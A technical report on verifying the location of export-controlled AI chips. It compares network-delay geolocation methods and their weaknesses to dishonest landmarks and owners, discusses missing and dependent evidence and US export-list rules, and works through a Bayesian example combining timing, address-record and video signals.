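Dishonest landmarks can also distort calibration. If an operator exaggerates how far away a landmark is, messages to it seem to travel faster than they do, and the honest landmarks that calibrate against it draw discs that are too large. The resulting region still contains the chip but may be too big to be useful. Sheng and colleagues remove the calibration points with the highest ratio of distance to delay. When every landmark is honest, though, this removes real fast routes and makes some discs too small, so they enlarge the resulting distances by a correction factor, 1.2 in their simulation. The factor needs testing on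 real routes, because a disc that is slightly too small does more harm than one slightly too large.

### Landmarks that give no answer

A landmark that gets no reply provides no information about distance, so the verifier should leave it out of the sorted list or, equivalently, treat its limit as infinite. If the landmark that gave 310 kilometres in the border example had received no reply, the sorted limits would be 40, 60, 330 and upwards, and allowing for two dishonest landmarks would give 330 kilometres. The allowance should stay at two, because nothing shows that the landmark without a reply was one of the dishonest ones.

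BFT-PoLoc instead sets each missing distance limit to zero once enough landmarks have reported and a timer has run out. The verifier discards the *f* smallest limits, so each zero uses up one of those discards. This is safe if every silent landmark is dishonest and has withheld its report, but not if a network fault has silenced honest landmarks. Suppose two more landmarks, both honest, join the ten in the border example but get no reply. The verifier discards their two zeros and is left with 40 kilometres, the false limit it should have discarded. Leaving the silent landmarks out gives 310 kilometres.

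Missing replies are common even when nobody is hiding anything. In a test of a rented machine said to be in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay got times from only 30 of 48 vantage points. Weinberg and colleagues timed web connections instead of ordinary pings because about 90% of the VPN servers they studied ignored pings. A chip's operator may also refuse to reply, but a verifier can't tell from a missing time alone whether the operator refused or a firewall blocked the request.

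Very slow replies raise the same issue. BFT-PoLoc leaves out any landmark whose reply took longer than the longest delay in its calibration data, which is reasonable because the calibration gives no limit for such delays. But in a test with eight hosts in Europe and South America that connected through VPN servers in the United States, Sheng and colleagues classed two hosts as dishonest because their replies were that slow. Both had claimed false locations, but a host with a poor connection could look the same, so "undecided" is the better result for a verifier who can give that answer.

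### How BFT-PoLoc performed

Sheng and colleagues tested 450 honest hosts and 206 that falsely claimed to be in the United States. All were ordinary internet nodes, not AI chips, and they answered standard pings without signing their replies. A claim passed if the host could be no farther than a set threshold from its claimed location.

| Landmarks | Threshold | Honest hosts wrongly rejected | False claims accepted |
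|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1,000 km | 20% | None |
| 37 | 1,000 km | 15% | None |
| 450 | 1,000 km | 5% | None |
| 450 | 1,500 km | 2% | 10% |

Raising the threshold to 1,500 kilometres reduced the number of honest hosts rejected, but it also accepted about 20 of the 206 false claims. Sheng and colleagues chose the 1,000-kilometre threshold knowing that every false claim in the test exceeded it, so the perfect score against false claims may not hold for new hosts. Errors in the records may also explain some of the rejections of honest hosts. If about 1% of RIPE Atlas registrations are wrong, four or five of the 450 hosts counted as honest were not at their registered locations.

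A threshold of 1,000 kilometres is also too loose for a data centre near a forbidden border, such as one in Hanoi or Seoul.

All these results assumed honest landmarks. Sheng and colleagues then examined the 450-landmark set with 2%, 5% or 10% of the landmarks dishonest (9, about 22 or 45 landmarks). Accuracy fell as the percentage rose. They report an error rate of 12% with 2% dishonest landmarks, compared with 5% when all were honest. That is a large increase for nine bad landmarks out of 450, and it suggests that many hosts had only a few landmarks with good routes to them.

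The test seems to have measured how much accuracy trimming loses rather than how well it resists an actual attack, since the description mentions discarding a percentage of the limits but no false readings. The description also refers to discarding the highest values, which is probably a slip, because the algorithm discards the smallest. Discarding the highest would not protect against a landmark that reports too short a distance, and it would not explain the loss of accuracy.

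Ignoring a 60-degree arc around the direction in which each host's location was least certain recovered 2 to 6 percentage points. This could be acceptable if the arc points out to sea, but not if it points towards the border in question, because the verifier then gives up the one limit it needed.

### Checking without trusted landmarks

*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) does without trusted landmarks. Each node in a network measures how long a random selection of the others take to respond, and publishes the results. Because the selection is random, a dishonest operator cannot choose which nodes check its own.

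VerLoc finds the point that best fits all the measured distances by minimising the squared errors. Much like averaging, this method gives an estimate that is pushed away from the true location if the slow replies all come from one side. Spain is in a corner of Europe, so most of its nodes' neighbours lie in one direction. In the simulations, 95% of the failed checks on Spanish nodes involved measurements from one side, compared with about 20% for Romania, which is more central.

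A confidence score protects against dishonest nodes. It is the share of a node's measurement pairs in which messages travelled at a plausible speed in both directions, given the claimed locations. An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so if a node's claimed location is nearer to an honest node than its true location is, its replies to that node look too slow. Kohls and Diaz reject any node that scores below 0.2. They can't set the threshold much higher, because more than half of an honest node's pairs fail even when nobody is attacking.

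Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 nodes in 15 European countries and increased the share of dishonest ones. VerLoc accepted no false locations until that share reached 30%, when it accepted three. But it already wrongly rejected 23 honest nodes at 20%, and 105 at 30%. Kohls and Diaz conclude that VerLoc copes with up to about 20% dishonest nodes.

This figure and BFT-PoLoc's much lower 2% measure different things. BFT-PoLoc's guarantee covers anything that a limited number of dishonest landmarks might do, while VerLoc's figure comes from simulating one strategy. Kohls and Diaz also tested VerLoc on 943 European nodes of Nym, an anonymity network, and found a median error of 60 kilometres, compared with 103 in simulations without attackers. For that test they raised the tolerance for slow messages from 1% to 20%, and a third of the nodes still scored below 0.2. Slow messages expose a false location,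 so the 20% figure for dishonest nodes may not hold at the looser setting. The locations treated as true in the test were town names that operators had typed in.

### Three trusted verifiers

*CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) takes the opposite approach and relies on three fully trusted servers, called verifiers, that form a triangle around the claimed location. Lines from a point inside a triangle to its corners divide it into three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the whole. If the point is outside, the three areas add up to more. CPV uses delays as the lengths of the sides and checks whether the areas match within a tolerance, up to 600 times per host. Adding delay generally makes the areas match less well, so it does not help a dishonest host.

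The test used 80 research computers in the United States and Canada and 34 triangles, the largest about the size of Spain. CPV wrongly rejected 12.3% of hosts inside the triangles and wrongly accepted 9% of those outside. When Abdou and colleagues left out the honest hosts close to a triangle's edge, these rates fell to 2% and 1.1%. They chose the best settings for each triangle using the same hosts, so error rates on new hosts would probably be higher.

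Delays in CPV often conflict because a direct route takes longer than a detour through a third point, so they cannot be the sides of any triangle. The check counts this against the host, even though ordinary routing may be the cause. Three servers also provide no redundancy. If one is wrongly registered, the other two cannot override it, and without it there is no triangle.

| Method | Whom the verifier has to trust | What happens when measurements conflict | Dishonest landmarks in tests | Hosts in tests |
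|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | All landmarks | Keeps the largest consistent set | None | 190 volunteers' computers, 2,269 VPN servers |
| Sheng and colleagues | All but a chosen number | Ignores the tightest limits in each direction | 2% to 10% | 656 internet nodes |
| Kohls and Diaz | Most nodes | Lowers the confidence score | 5% to 35%, simulated | 1,000 simulated nodes, 943 real ones |
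| Abdou and colleagues | All three verifiers | Counts the failed check against the host | None | 80 research computers |

For AI chips, IAPS favours the approach of Sheng and colleagues because it produces a region instead of a point and does not require landmarks in a fixed pattern. That seems the right choice for a verifier who needs to know which locations the evidence rules out. But IAPS overstates the method's strength in saying that it maintains accuracy when some landmarks are compromised, because the method keeps the chip inside the region by making the region larger.

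IAPS would also repeat suspicious measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip. This deals with congestion and brief outages, but a landmark with the wrong registered position will produce the same error every day until someone corrects it. Regularly timing the landmarks against one another can expose such errors, though a conflict between two landmarks does not show which one is wrong. When Izhikevich and colleagues reviewed an earlier check of this kind, they found three cases in which the reference machine, not the suspected probe, appeared to be misplaced.

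## Preparing different kinds of evidence to be combined

Landmarks all produce distance limits, so a verifier can compare the limits directly even when they conflict. But a timing region is an area on a map, an address record gives a country, a live video shows a room, and a bill of lading describes a journey that may have ended months ago, so they have no unit in common. Before combining them in one calculation, the verifier has to decide which possible locations to compare, which period to consider, how reliable each source is, and whether one mistake could have affected several sources.

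### One list of possible locations

The list should cover everywhere the chip could be, with no overlaps. In VerLoc, Kohls and Diaz divide the map into countries or other zones so that every node is in exactly one, and calculate a probability for each zone. A much shorter list is enough for a verifier checking one chip, such as the declared site, a restricted country and everywhere else.

A list of possible locations can easily omit "everywhere else". If the list names only two places, evidence against one counts in favour of the other, although the chip may be in neither. Alpay and Alpay rejected a list of mostly distant decoys, which does not rule out neighbouring countries. They say their certificate proves that the measured evidence is consistent, which is weaker than proving where the machine was.

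It is also risky to let any entry fall to zero. In a calculation that multiplies probabilities, an entry at zero stays there, even if an inspector later finds the chip in that very place. *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026), a paper on locating the machines that relay internet traffic, describes one way to prevent this. The method adds up the weighted support that each source gives each candidate place and turns the totals into probabilities. It then mixes in a small equal share for every candidate:

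*p*′ = (1 − γ)*p* + γ/*K*,

where *K* is the number of candidates and γ is the share set aside. With three candidates and γ at 0.03, a place that would have had no probability at all gets 1%. The right size for γ is a matter of judgement.

### One period, and evidence that ages

To use a timed reply or an inspection as evidence about a later date, the verifier has to allow for the chance that someone has moved the chip since.

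Suppose an inspector finds a chip at its declared site and nobody checks again for 90 days. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone moves it, the chance that it has not moved is

0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.914,

or about 91%. After a year without a check it is about 69%. To keep it above 99%, the verifier would have to check roughly every ten days.

The 0.1% rate makes the arithmetic easy but is probably much too high for an ordinary data centre, since it implies that almost a third of the chips leave every year. A constant rate is also a poor model of smuggling, because a shell company that intends to divert its chips will probably do so soon after delivery, or soon after a check if it knows the next one is months away. Chips usually move in batches, so if each of 1,000 chips has a 91% chance of still being in place, the true number could easily be 1,000 or none.

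The verifier has to divide the remaining 9% among the other entries on the list rather than assign it all to the restricted country, because the owner may have sent the chip for repair or sold it to a company across town. A second successful check on day 90 removes the doubt about that day and much of the doubt about the days in between, because to have been elsewhere on those days, the chip would have had to leave and come back.

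*Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) notes that information becomes partly obsolete with time, at rates that vary from one piece to another. An inspection report becomes obsolete when someone moves the chips, while an address record becomes obsolete when a company starts using its addresses somewhere else.

The date on a record is not always a good guide to its accuracy. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) compared the registered locations of blocks of internet addresses with locations estimated from timing measurements. Recently updated records were more likely than older ones to conflict with the measurements, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The effect was stronger for IPv6, the newer type of internet address.

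### How reliable a source is for this question

Beverly and colleagues found that more than 98% of the address blocks were consistent with their registrations, but it would be a mistake to use 98% as the reliability of an address record. They located the blocks only by region, using the areas covered by the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses. Malaysia and China are in the same registry's region, so an address registered in one and used in the other would pass the test. The 98% also describes address blocks in general, and most of their users have no reason to hide anything.

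An accurate record may still give a location other than that of the machines. The North American registry told Beverly and colleagues about a hosting provider that used its IP addresses in a Tokyo data centre for a customer in Estonia. A record could correctly list the provider's location, Tokyo or Estonia, but the machines are in Tokyo.

The choice of database matters too. Beverly and colleagues looked up address blocks in use outside their registered region in three commercial databases. Depending on the registry, IPinfo placed 65% to 92% of them outside that region, and DB-IP only 7% to 38%. One of the colleagues, Gasser, works for IPinfo, so an independent repeat would be useful, but the gap is too large for a verifier to treat "address records" as one source with one reliability.

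A source can also be reliable but unable to detect a particular problem. *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification* (Ootani, 2026) scored phones' reported locations with a weighted sum of five signals and tested the score on 10,000 simulated journeys, some with faked locations. The best pair of signals reached 0.84 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, while all five together reached 0.67. The extra signals made the result worse because a signal that cannot recognise a particular kind of fake gives it a good score, which then counts as evidence that the location is genuine.

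If a camera were watching a rack of replica servers, a simple weighted sum would count each day of undisturbed footage as evidence that the chips were there. The verifier should instead ask how different the footage would look if the chips had gone. If it would look the same, the footage should get no weight in deciding whether the chips are there.

### Double counting

Suppose a company has its head office in a restricted country and its servers in Malaysia. The registration record for its internet addresses lists the head office's location. Two location databases copy that record, so a verifier who consults them finds that both put the chip in the restricted country.

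Suppose each database is wrong about one address in ten. These two databases are both wrong whenever the registration record is wrong, so they are wrong together one time in ten. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong together only one time in a hundred, and their agreement would be strong evidence. Here the second look-up adds nothing, and a verifier who treats it as separate evidence counts the registration record twice.

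This is a realistic problem. Beverly and colleagues note that many location databases draw partly on registration records, and their results suggest that two of the three they tested may still do so. Databases also use "geofeeds", files in which networks publish the locations of their own addresses. *Geoflaw* (2026), a study of errors in these files, found that the share of geofeed references complying with the relevant standard fell from 90% to 61% in three months because of one operator. The faults were in how registries pointed to the files, and the locations were not necessarily wrong, but the fall shows how far one organisation's mistakes can spread.

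A verifier can test whether two location databases share a source by checking whether they make the same mistakes, which requires a set of addresses whose true locations the verifier knows. This is a better test than overall agreement, because two accurate databases would agree almost everywhere even if they had never shared anything. *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) reported a correlation of over 0.99 between two databases and raised the suspicion that many databases shared a source, but the correlation alone doesn't prove it. Databases that share a source can also disagree, because two companies can process the same faulty file differently.

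*Combining Uncertain and Paradoxical Evidences for DSm Hybrid Models* treats sources as independent if they work by unrelated mechanisms or do not share knowledge. For chips, the second condition is harder to meet. In the inspection procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company supplies the inventory list, floor plan and shipping records before the inspector arrives or the video call begins. They recommend comparing what the inspector sees with those records and investigating any discrepancy. A mismatch would be informative, but a match would be less so, because the same company prepared both the records and the room.

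### How much a partly dependent source adds

Most sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. One database might combine the registration record with its own timing measurements, for example. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then *k* sources are worth

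*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Two databases with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.3.

Shao and colleagues also worked out exact values for yes-or-no reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. They measured dependence as the correlation between whether one report from a source is right and whether another is. The table compares the results for three reports that agree.

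| Dependence between the reports | Worth in independent reports, yes-or-no model | Worth according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even modest dependence between reports removes much of the value of extra ones. The two columns also differ in their middle rows, so the verifier needs a model of how the errors arise as well as their correlation.

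Counting each source only once is safe when reports are copies of one another, but it discards evidence when they are partly independent. Language models could do much of the reading in document checks, and Shao and colleagues gave this rule to four of them. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule in all 744 test cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rule did harm when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. If the dependence between reports is unknown, cautious combination rules can avoid counting any information twice by giving up some of it.

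### The evidence function

*Towards Harder Location Proofs* proposes a general framework for these preparations. John, who founded Astral, a project on proving location, wrote it for people who want to know where the computers that run the Ethereum blockchain are. The framework applies to chips with little change.

1. The claim, *C* = (*x*, *L*, *T*), states that an object *x* was in region *L* during period *T*.
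2. Signals are raw observations, such as a set of round-trip times.
3. Each system processes its own signals into a signed record called a stamp. A landmark network might produce a stamp containing a feasible region.
4. The evidence, *E*, is the set of stamps that bear on the claim.
5. An evidence function compares *E* with *C* and produces a list of scores, *P* = (*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ), for qualities such as spatial accuracy and resistance to forgery. John calls this a credibility vector.
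6. A weighting turns the vector into one number between 0 and 1, which the verifier compares with a threshold.

The evidence function accounts for how independent the stamps are, how robust each system is, and how closely the evidence fits the object, place and period in the claim. Stamps need not come from electronic measurements. Astral's *Location Proofs* lists seven categories of evidence, including legal documents such as bills of lading.

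Keeping the last two steps separate is the most useful part of the framework. Two governments could agree on what the evidence was and how good it was, yet set different thresholds for acting on it. One could also give no weight to a stamp from a company it distrusted. If they used a single score from the start, they could not tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about the risk.

Export controls need a stricter definition of the claim, though. John's version is true if the object was in the region at *some* time during the period, so a chip that spent one day of March in Malaysia and the other thirty in China would satisfy it. An export condition requires the chip to have been in the permitted region *throughout* the period, which no single stamp can show.

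John also suggests that adding valid, independent evidence should always increase certainty. It does on average, but one conflicting signal can rightly leave a verifier less certain. Another proposed condition, that forging all the signals should cost more than the forger stands to gain, is sensible but hard to meet. A shipment of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each is worth $30 million, and a smuggler can spread the cost of one deception over the whole shipment.

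The framework does not include a formula for the evidence function. John leaves open which qualities belong in the vector, how to compare the strength of different systems, and how to measure the correlation between them. John's example combines network timing with satellite signals and treats them as nearly independent because they rely on different physics. But if both stamps relied on the same key in the device, anyone who extracted the key could undermine both. The framework is a good checklist, but it can't yet be used for calculation because no one has measured dependence between real systems.

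### When a signal is missing

A signal may be missing because the verifier never requested it, an accident prevented it from arriving, or the owner refused to provide it.

If nobody asked for a video, its absence is not evidence of where the chip is. The same is true if an accident prevented the video, provided the accident was equally likely wherever the chip was. A cable fault that disconnected a whole city meets that condition, but a fault that affected only the chip's rack may not. A refusal can be evidence of diversion if owners of diverted chips refuse more often than other owners do. Its weight depends on how often honest owners refuse, perhaps to protect a customer's secrets, and nobody has published those figures for AI chips.

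When an owner doesn't return a requested chip, the verifier usually sees only that nothing arrived, so it needs to record when the request went out, whether the owner received it, the deadline, and any explanation the owner gave. Avellar and Grunewald would treat failure to return a chip as grounds for further investigation or an on-site inspection, not as proof of diversion.

Some scoring systems give a missing signal's weight to the others. Ootani does this for phones, which often lack a particular sensor. An uncooperative chip owner can exploit this by withholding a signal that would lower the score. Suppose a signal with a fifth of the weight would have scored zero, and all the others score 0.8. The total would be 0.64, below Ootani's default pass mark of 0.7. If the owner withholds that signal and the others take over its weight, the total rises to 0.8 and the location passes.

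US export rules already distinguish a check that could not be completed from a check that someone prevented. Under eCFR's *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, BIS may put a foreign company on its Unverified List if it cannot complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control, such as when the company cannot show what happened to the goods or BIS cannot find the company. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements* allows the agency to use the more restrictive Entity List if the company blocked the check, gave false information or engaged in "dilatory or evasive conduct". The company's conduct must be connected to the failure of the check.

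The Unverified List and the Entity List used to overlap. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013) separated them by removing a company's own lack of cooperation as a reason for putting it on the Unverified List. They still overlap when a host government keeps obstructing checks. According to JD Supra, under a 2022 policy BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if a check is not completed within 60 days. If the host government is preventing the check, BIS can add the company to the Entity List after another 60 days.

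Small Leopard Electronics moved from the first list to the second in 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS listed the company as unverified in 2023 and accused it of repeated evasive conduct during a later check. BIS also linked the company to a transaction involving a supplier to an Iranian procurement network, so the evasion was not the only evidence against it.

### One chip and three signals

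An invented case brings these problems together. An owner has registered a chip at a permitted site, and the verifier wants to know where it was on one particular day. There are three hypotheses:

- **A**: the chip was at the permitted site.
- **C**: it was in a restricted country.
- **O**: it was somewhere else.

*O* includes a building next to the permitted site as well as other countries, so it does not always mean a violation. The verifier has three signals from that day.

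| Signal | Result | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies, signed by the chip | Support *A* | The calibrated region excludes *C* only if the chip's connection is an ordinary one, and it also covers places near the site that belong to *O* |
| Address record | Points to *C* | The record may give a head office or be out of date |
| Live video | The operator received a request but supplied nothing | The verifier doesn't know whether this was an accident or a refusal |

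The verifier consulted only one address database, so there is no duplicate record to count. But timing and the address record both depend on the chip's network connection, so an unusual connection could affect both. We treat them as independent for simplicity, an assumption a real verifier would have to check. The numbers used later for this case are illustrative, not measurements of real chips or owners.

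## Combining the evidence with Bayesian probability

To combine the three signals in the invented case using Bayesian probability, the verifier estimates how likely each signal would be if the chip were at the permitted site (*A*), in the restricted country (*C*) or somewhere else (*O*).

### Bayes' rule with two hypotheses

The rule is easiest to follow with only *A* and *C*. If *E* is the evidence, then

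*P*(*A*|*E*) / *P*(*C*|*E*) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*C*)] × [*P*(*E*|*A*) / *P*(*E*|*C*)].

*P*(*A*|*E*) is the posterior, the probability of *A* once the verifier has seen the evidence. *P*(*A*) is the prior, its probability beforehand. *P*(*E*|*A*) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if *A* is true. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Before seeing any evidence, the verifier gives *A* a probability of 95% and *C* 3%, so the odds are about 32 to 1 in favour of *A*. A chip at the permitted site would produce this timing result 80% of the time, and a chip in the restricted country 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 40, which raises the odds to about 1,270 to 1. The address record would point to the restricted country for 5% of chips at the permitted site and 60% of chips in the restricted country. This likelihood ratio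 is one-twelfth, which lowers the odds to about 106 to 1.

People often confuse the likelihood with the posterior. If only 5% of chips at their permitted sites have a record pointing to the restricted country, *C*, it doesn't follow that a chip with such a record is 95% likely to be in *C*. Of 10,000 chips, 9,500 are at their permitted sites, and 475 of those have a record that points to *C*. Another 300 are in *C*, and 180 of those have a record that points there. The remaining 200 are elsewhere, and 10 of those have a record that points to *C*. Of the 665 chips whose records point to *C*, only 180, or 27%, are there.

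### The calculation with three hypotheses

For any number of hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂, …, the rule is

*P*(*H*ᵢ|*E*) = *P*(*H*ᵢ) *P*(*E*|*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *P*(*H*ⱼ) *P*(*E*|*H*ⱼ).

The verifier multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1. If the signals are independent, the verifier can multiply their likelihoods together to get the combined likelihood.

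| | *A*: permitted site | *C*: restricted country | *O*: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood of the timing result | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of the address record | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.038 | 0.00036 | 0.00005 |
| **Posterior from two signals** | **98.9%** | **0.9%** | **0.1%** |
| Likelihood of the missing video | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New product | 0.0038 | 0.000288 | 0.00004 |
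| **Posterior from all three** | **92.1%** | **7.0%** | **1.0%** |

The likelihoods in a row need not add up to 1, because each is the probability of the same result assuming a different location. The verifier can consider the signals in any order and get the same answer.

The missing video raises the chance that the chip is in the restricted country from about 1 in 107 to 1 in 14. This increase comes entirely from the assumption that owners of misplaced chips fail to supply a video eight times as often as other owners.

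### Where the numbers would come from

BIS could estimate the prior for *C* by inspecting or recalling randomly chosen chips of one kind and finding what share were in restricted countries. The sample would have to be large, because even if 3% of the chips were in restricted countries, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Until someone runs such a programme, the priors are a matter of judgement.

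The timing likelihoods are the easiest to measure, at least for honest owners. A verifier could estimate the 0.80 by timing chips at sites it had just inspected and counting how often the result fitted the site. It could base the 0.02 on the calibration data that landmarks would collect under IAPS's proposal by timing one another, since these show how often a server in one known place looks as though it could be in another. But landmarks have ordinary connections, and their operators have no reason to deceive. The likelihood for *C* also has to cover owners with unusual connections, and the verifier would have to use judgement for that part.

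The 0.05 for *O* is an average over very different places. A chip in the building next door would fit the timing result as well as one at the site, while a chip on another continent would almost never fit. If 5% of the chips in *O* are next door and the rest fit 1% of the time, the average is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.05.

*C* needs the same treatment if the restricted country is large, because a chip just across the border is much harder to distinguish from one at the site than a chip 3,000 kilometres inland is.

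The verifier could measure the 0.05 for the address record at *A* by using the same database to look up machines in similar data centres whose locations it already knows. It should count only the errors that point to *C*, since a record wrongly placing the chip in France would be a different signal. The 0.60 is harder to measure because investigators know the addresses only of the diverted chips they have found, and a disproportionate share of those probably came from careless smugglers.

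The video likelihoods are guesses for now, and the posterior for *A* depends heavily on them. It would be 98.3% if honest owners failed to supply a video half the time instead of one time in ten, and 53.7% if they failed only one time in a hundred. A verifier could improve the guesses by inspecting a random sample of the sites that did not respond and recording what it found.

### From discs to a map of likelihoods

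The three timing likelihoods summarize a whole map in three numbers. The discs used earlier are a crude version of such a map. Each landmark assigns 1 to every place inside its disc and 0 to every place outside, and multiplying these values across landmarks gives the region where the discs overlap. If one disc is wrong, its zeros can eliminate the true location.

*Octant* (Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer, 2007) replaced the all-or-nothing rule with weights. Each landmark gives a maximum and a minimum distance to the machine, which together make a ring. The ring's weight falls exponentially as the delay gets longer, because distant landmarks are less reliable. Where rings overlap, their weights add up, and the final region is made up of the areas with the highest totals. A single bad ring therefore lowers the total for the true location without eliminating it. On research computers and public servers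 in North America, Octant's median error was 35 kilometres, compared with about 113 for the best of three earlier methods. Its totals rank places but are not probabilities, so a place with twice the weight is not necessarily twice as likely.

Later methods made more use of probability. *GeoWeight* (Arif, Karunasekera and Kulkarni, 2010) divided the area between the inner and outer limits into smaller parts and weighted each by the probability that the machine was there. It located the same North American machines more accurately than Octant or Gueye and colleagues' calibrated discs. *Spotter* (Laki, Matray and colleagues, 2011) found that delay and distance followed the same general distribution for every landmark, so it pooled all the calibration data into one model. This makes the result less vulnerable to a few odd measurements at one landmark.

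Kallus, Hága and colleagues (2011), in *Complex Geography of the Internet Network*, describe the map that Spotter produces. Each landmark contributes a ring-shaped surface of probability, highest at the distance that best fits the delay and lower on both sides, and the machine is most likely to be where the rings meet. Spotter divides the Earth's surface into cells whose probabilities add up to 1. In Bayesian form, the probability of cell *k* is proportional to

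*p*(*k*) × *f*(*T*₁|*d*₁ₖ) × *f*(*T*₂|*d*₂ₖ) × … × *f*(*T*ₙ|*d*ₙₖ),

where *p*(*k*) is the cell's prior, *T*ᵢ is the round-trip time to landmark *i*, *d*ᵢₖ is the distance from that landmark to the cell, and *f* is the delay model. Adding up the cells in each country gives the probability that the machine is there. A verifier who wants to combine that total with other signals has to remember that it already includes a prior, and must not apply another.

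### Bayes' rule on 3,107 counties

In *A Learning-based Approach for IP Geolocation*, Eriksson, Barford and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate which county of the mainland United States a router was in. Routers, the machines that pass internet traffic along, tend to be where people are, so the prior for each county was its share of the population. They learned the likelihoods from routers whose counties they already knew, using the delay from each of 78 computers and the number of machines in between.

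Eriksson and colleagues' estimates had an average error of about 406 kilometres, compared with 519 kilometres for calibrated discs. When they removed the population prior, the average error rose by only about 15 kilometres, to 421. A prior matters less when there are many good measurements, so it may matter more for the chip in the shared example, which has only a few. One weakness of the test is that it took the true locations from a commercial database that was itself rated only 82% accurate to within 40 kilometres.

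They multiplied the likelihoods as though the measurements were independent, although they knew this was false. They defend this by citing earlier research in which the assumption did little harm to the choice of the most probable category. That is good enough for finding a router, where only the top-ranked county matters. But a verifier needs the probability itself, and multiplying dependent signals exaggerates it. If two copies of one address record each have a likelihood ratio of 12, treating them as independent gives 144 instead of 12. The verifier would still rank the places in the same order, but would be much too sure of the answer.

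Eriksson and colleagues weakened some of the evidence by giving each measurement a weight *w*, which was smaller for landmarks with longer delays. This amounts to raising the measurement's likelihood to the power *w*, so a weight of one-half reduces a likelihood ratio of 40 to about 6.

### When the delay is deliberate

All these delay models learn from machines whose owners are not interfering with the replies. In such data, a long delay is evidence of distance, so using a slow reply to set a minimum distance, as Octant does, makes sense. Sheng and colleagues warn that noise-reduction methods are very vulnerable to people who deliberately depart from the expected behaviour. An owner can add delay, which a model trained on data without such interference will count as extra distance.

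The resulting map can be precise but wrong. A ring puts most of its probability near one distance, so extra delay moves that probability to the wrong distance. In Weinberg and colleagues' test, slow web browsers were enough to make Spotter's estimates wrong, without any deception.

If the owner might be interfering, the likelihood should fall to almost nothing at distances that light could not have covered in the time measured, and stay nearly flat at all shorter distances. Like the discs, this likelihood limits only how far the chip can be from a landmark, but it also allows for a faulty landmark because it never falls all the way to zero. For honest owners, the resulting map is less precise than the ordinary model's.

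### Allowing for a source that may be wrong

A verifier rarely knows whether an owner is interfering, but it can put a probability on the possibility. Let ε be the chance that a source has failed, whether through deceit or by accident. The likelihood becomes

*P*(*E*|*H*) = (1 − ε) *P*(*E*|*H*, source working) + ε *P*(*E*|*H*, source failed).

Say an ordinary delay model gives a certain set of reply times a probability of 0.20 at the permitted site and 0.002 in the restricted country, a ratio of 100. The verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner controls the delays, and that these times would then have a probability of 0.20 in either place. The likelihood for *A* stays at 0.20, but the likelihood for *C* rises to

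0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0218,

and the ratio falls from 100 to about 9. An owner who has diverted a chip has more reason to interfere than one who has not. If the verifier assumes no interference at *A* and a 50% chance of it at *C*, the ratio is only 2.

The failure term limits how much any one signal can contribute. If a source has a 2% chance of failing in a way that makes a chip in *C* look as if it were at *A*, the likelihood for *C* can't be less than 0.02, and the ratio can't exceed 50, however precise the instrument. The timing result in the shared example has a ratio of 40, close to that maximum. Without this term, a very precise measurement could have a ratio of a million and outweigh an inspector's report that the rack was empty.

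Repeating the measurement does not remove the limit if the cause persists. A private line that distorts a measurement on Monday will probably still be there on Friday. Multiplying three likelihoods of 0.02 gives 0.000008, but if the same fault affected all three readings, the right figure is still 0.02. To get past the limit, the verifier needs a different kind of evidence, such as a site visit.

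The size of ε is mostly a matter of judgement, because a verifier can count accidental failures but not deceptions it hasn't noticed.

### Conflicting hints about internet routers

Locating internet routers is a good test of these ideas on real, conflicting records. It is also close to chip verification, since IAPS suggests checking suspicious timing results against the network path and address databases. *Overconfident Coordinates* (June 2026) uses traceroutes, which list the routers that a message passes through and the round-trip time to each. Researchers often look up each router in a database and accept the answer. On one path from South Africa to Hawaii, the databases put two consecutive routers in São Paulo and Miami, although the round-trip time rose by only 3 milliseconds between them. The cities are more than 6,000 kilometres apart, and light in fibre would take over 60 milliseconds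 to travel there and back.

The paper's method, Path Consistency Scoring (PCS), considers the whole path at once.

1. For each router, it lists candidate cities from a commercial database, the router's name (which often contains a city or airport code), network operators' own location files, and records of the exchange points where networks meet.
2. It converts the weighted support for each city into a probability, with 5% set aside to share equally among the candidates, as described earlier.
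3. For each pair of consecutive routers, it estimates how plausible the jump between two cities is, given the extra round-trip time. This combines the speed of light in fibre with the usual delays between the two countries, learned from 38.6 million earlier traceroutes. A jump that seems too fast gets a very low probability instead of zero, because traceroute times are noisy.
4. It finds the sequence of cities that best fits both the hints and the delays.
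5. It takes the logarithm of each probability along that sequence, adds them up and divides by the number of routers. The result is the path's consistency score.

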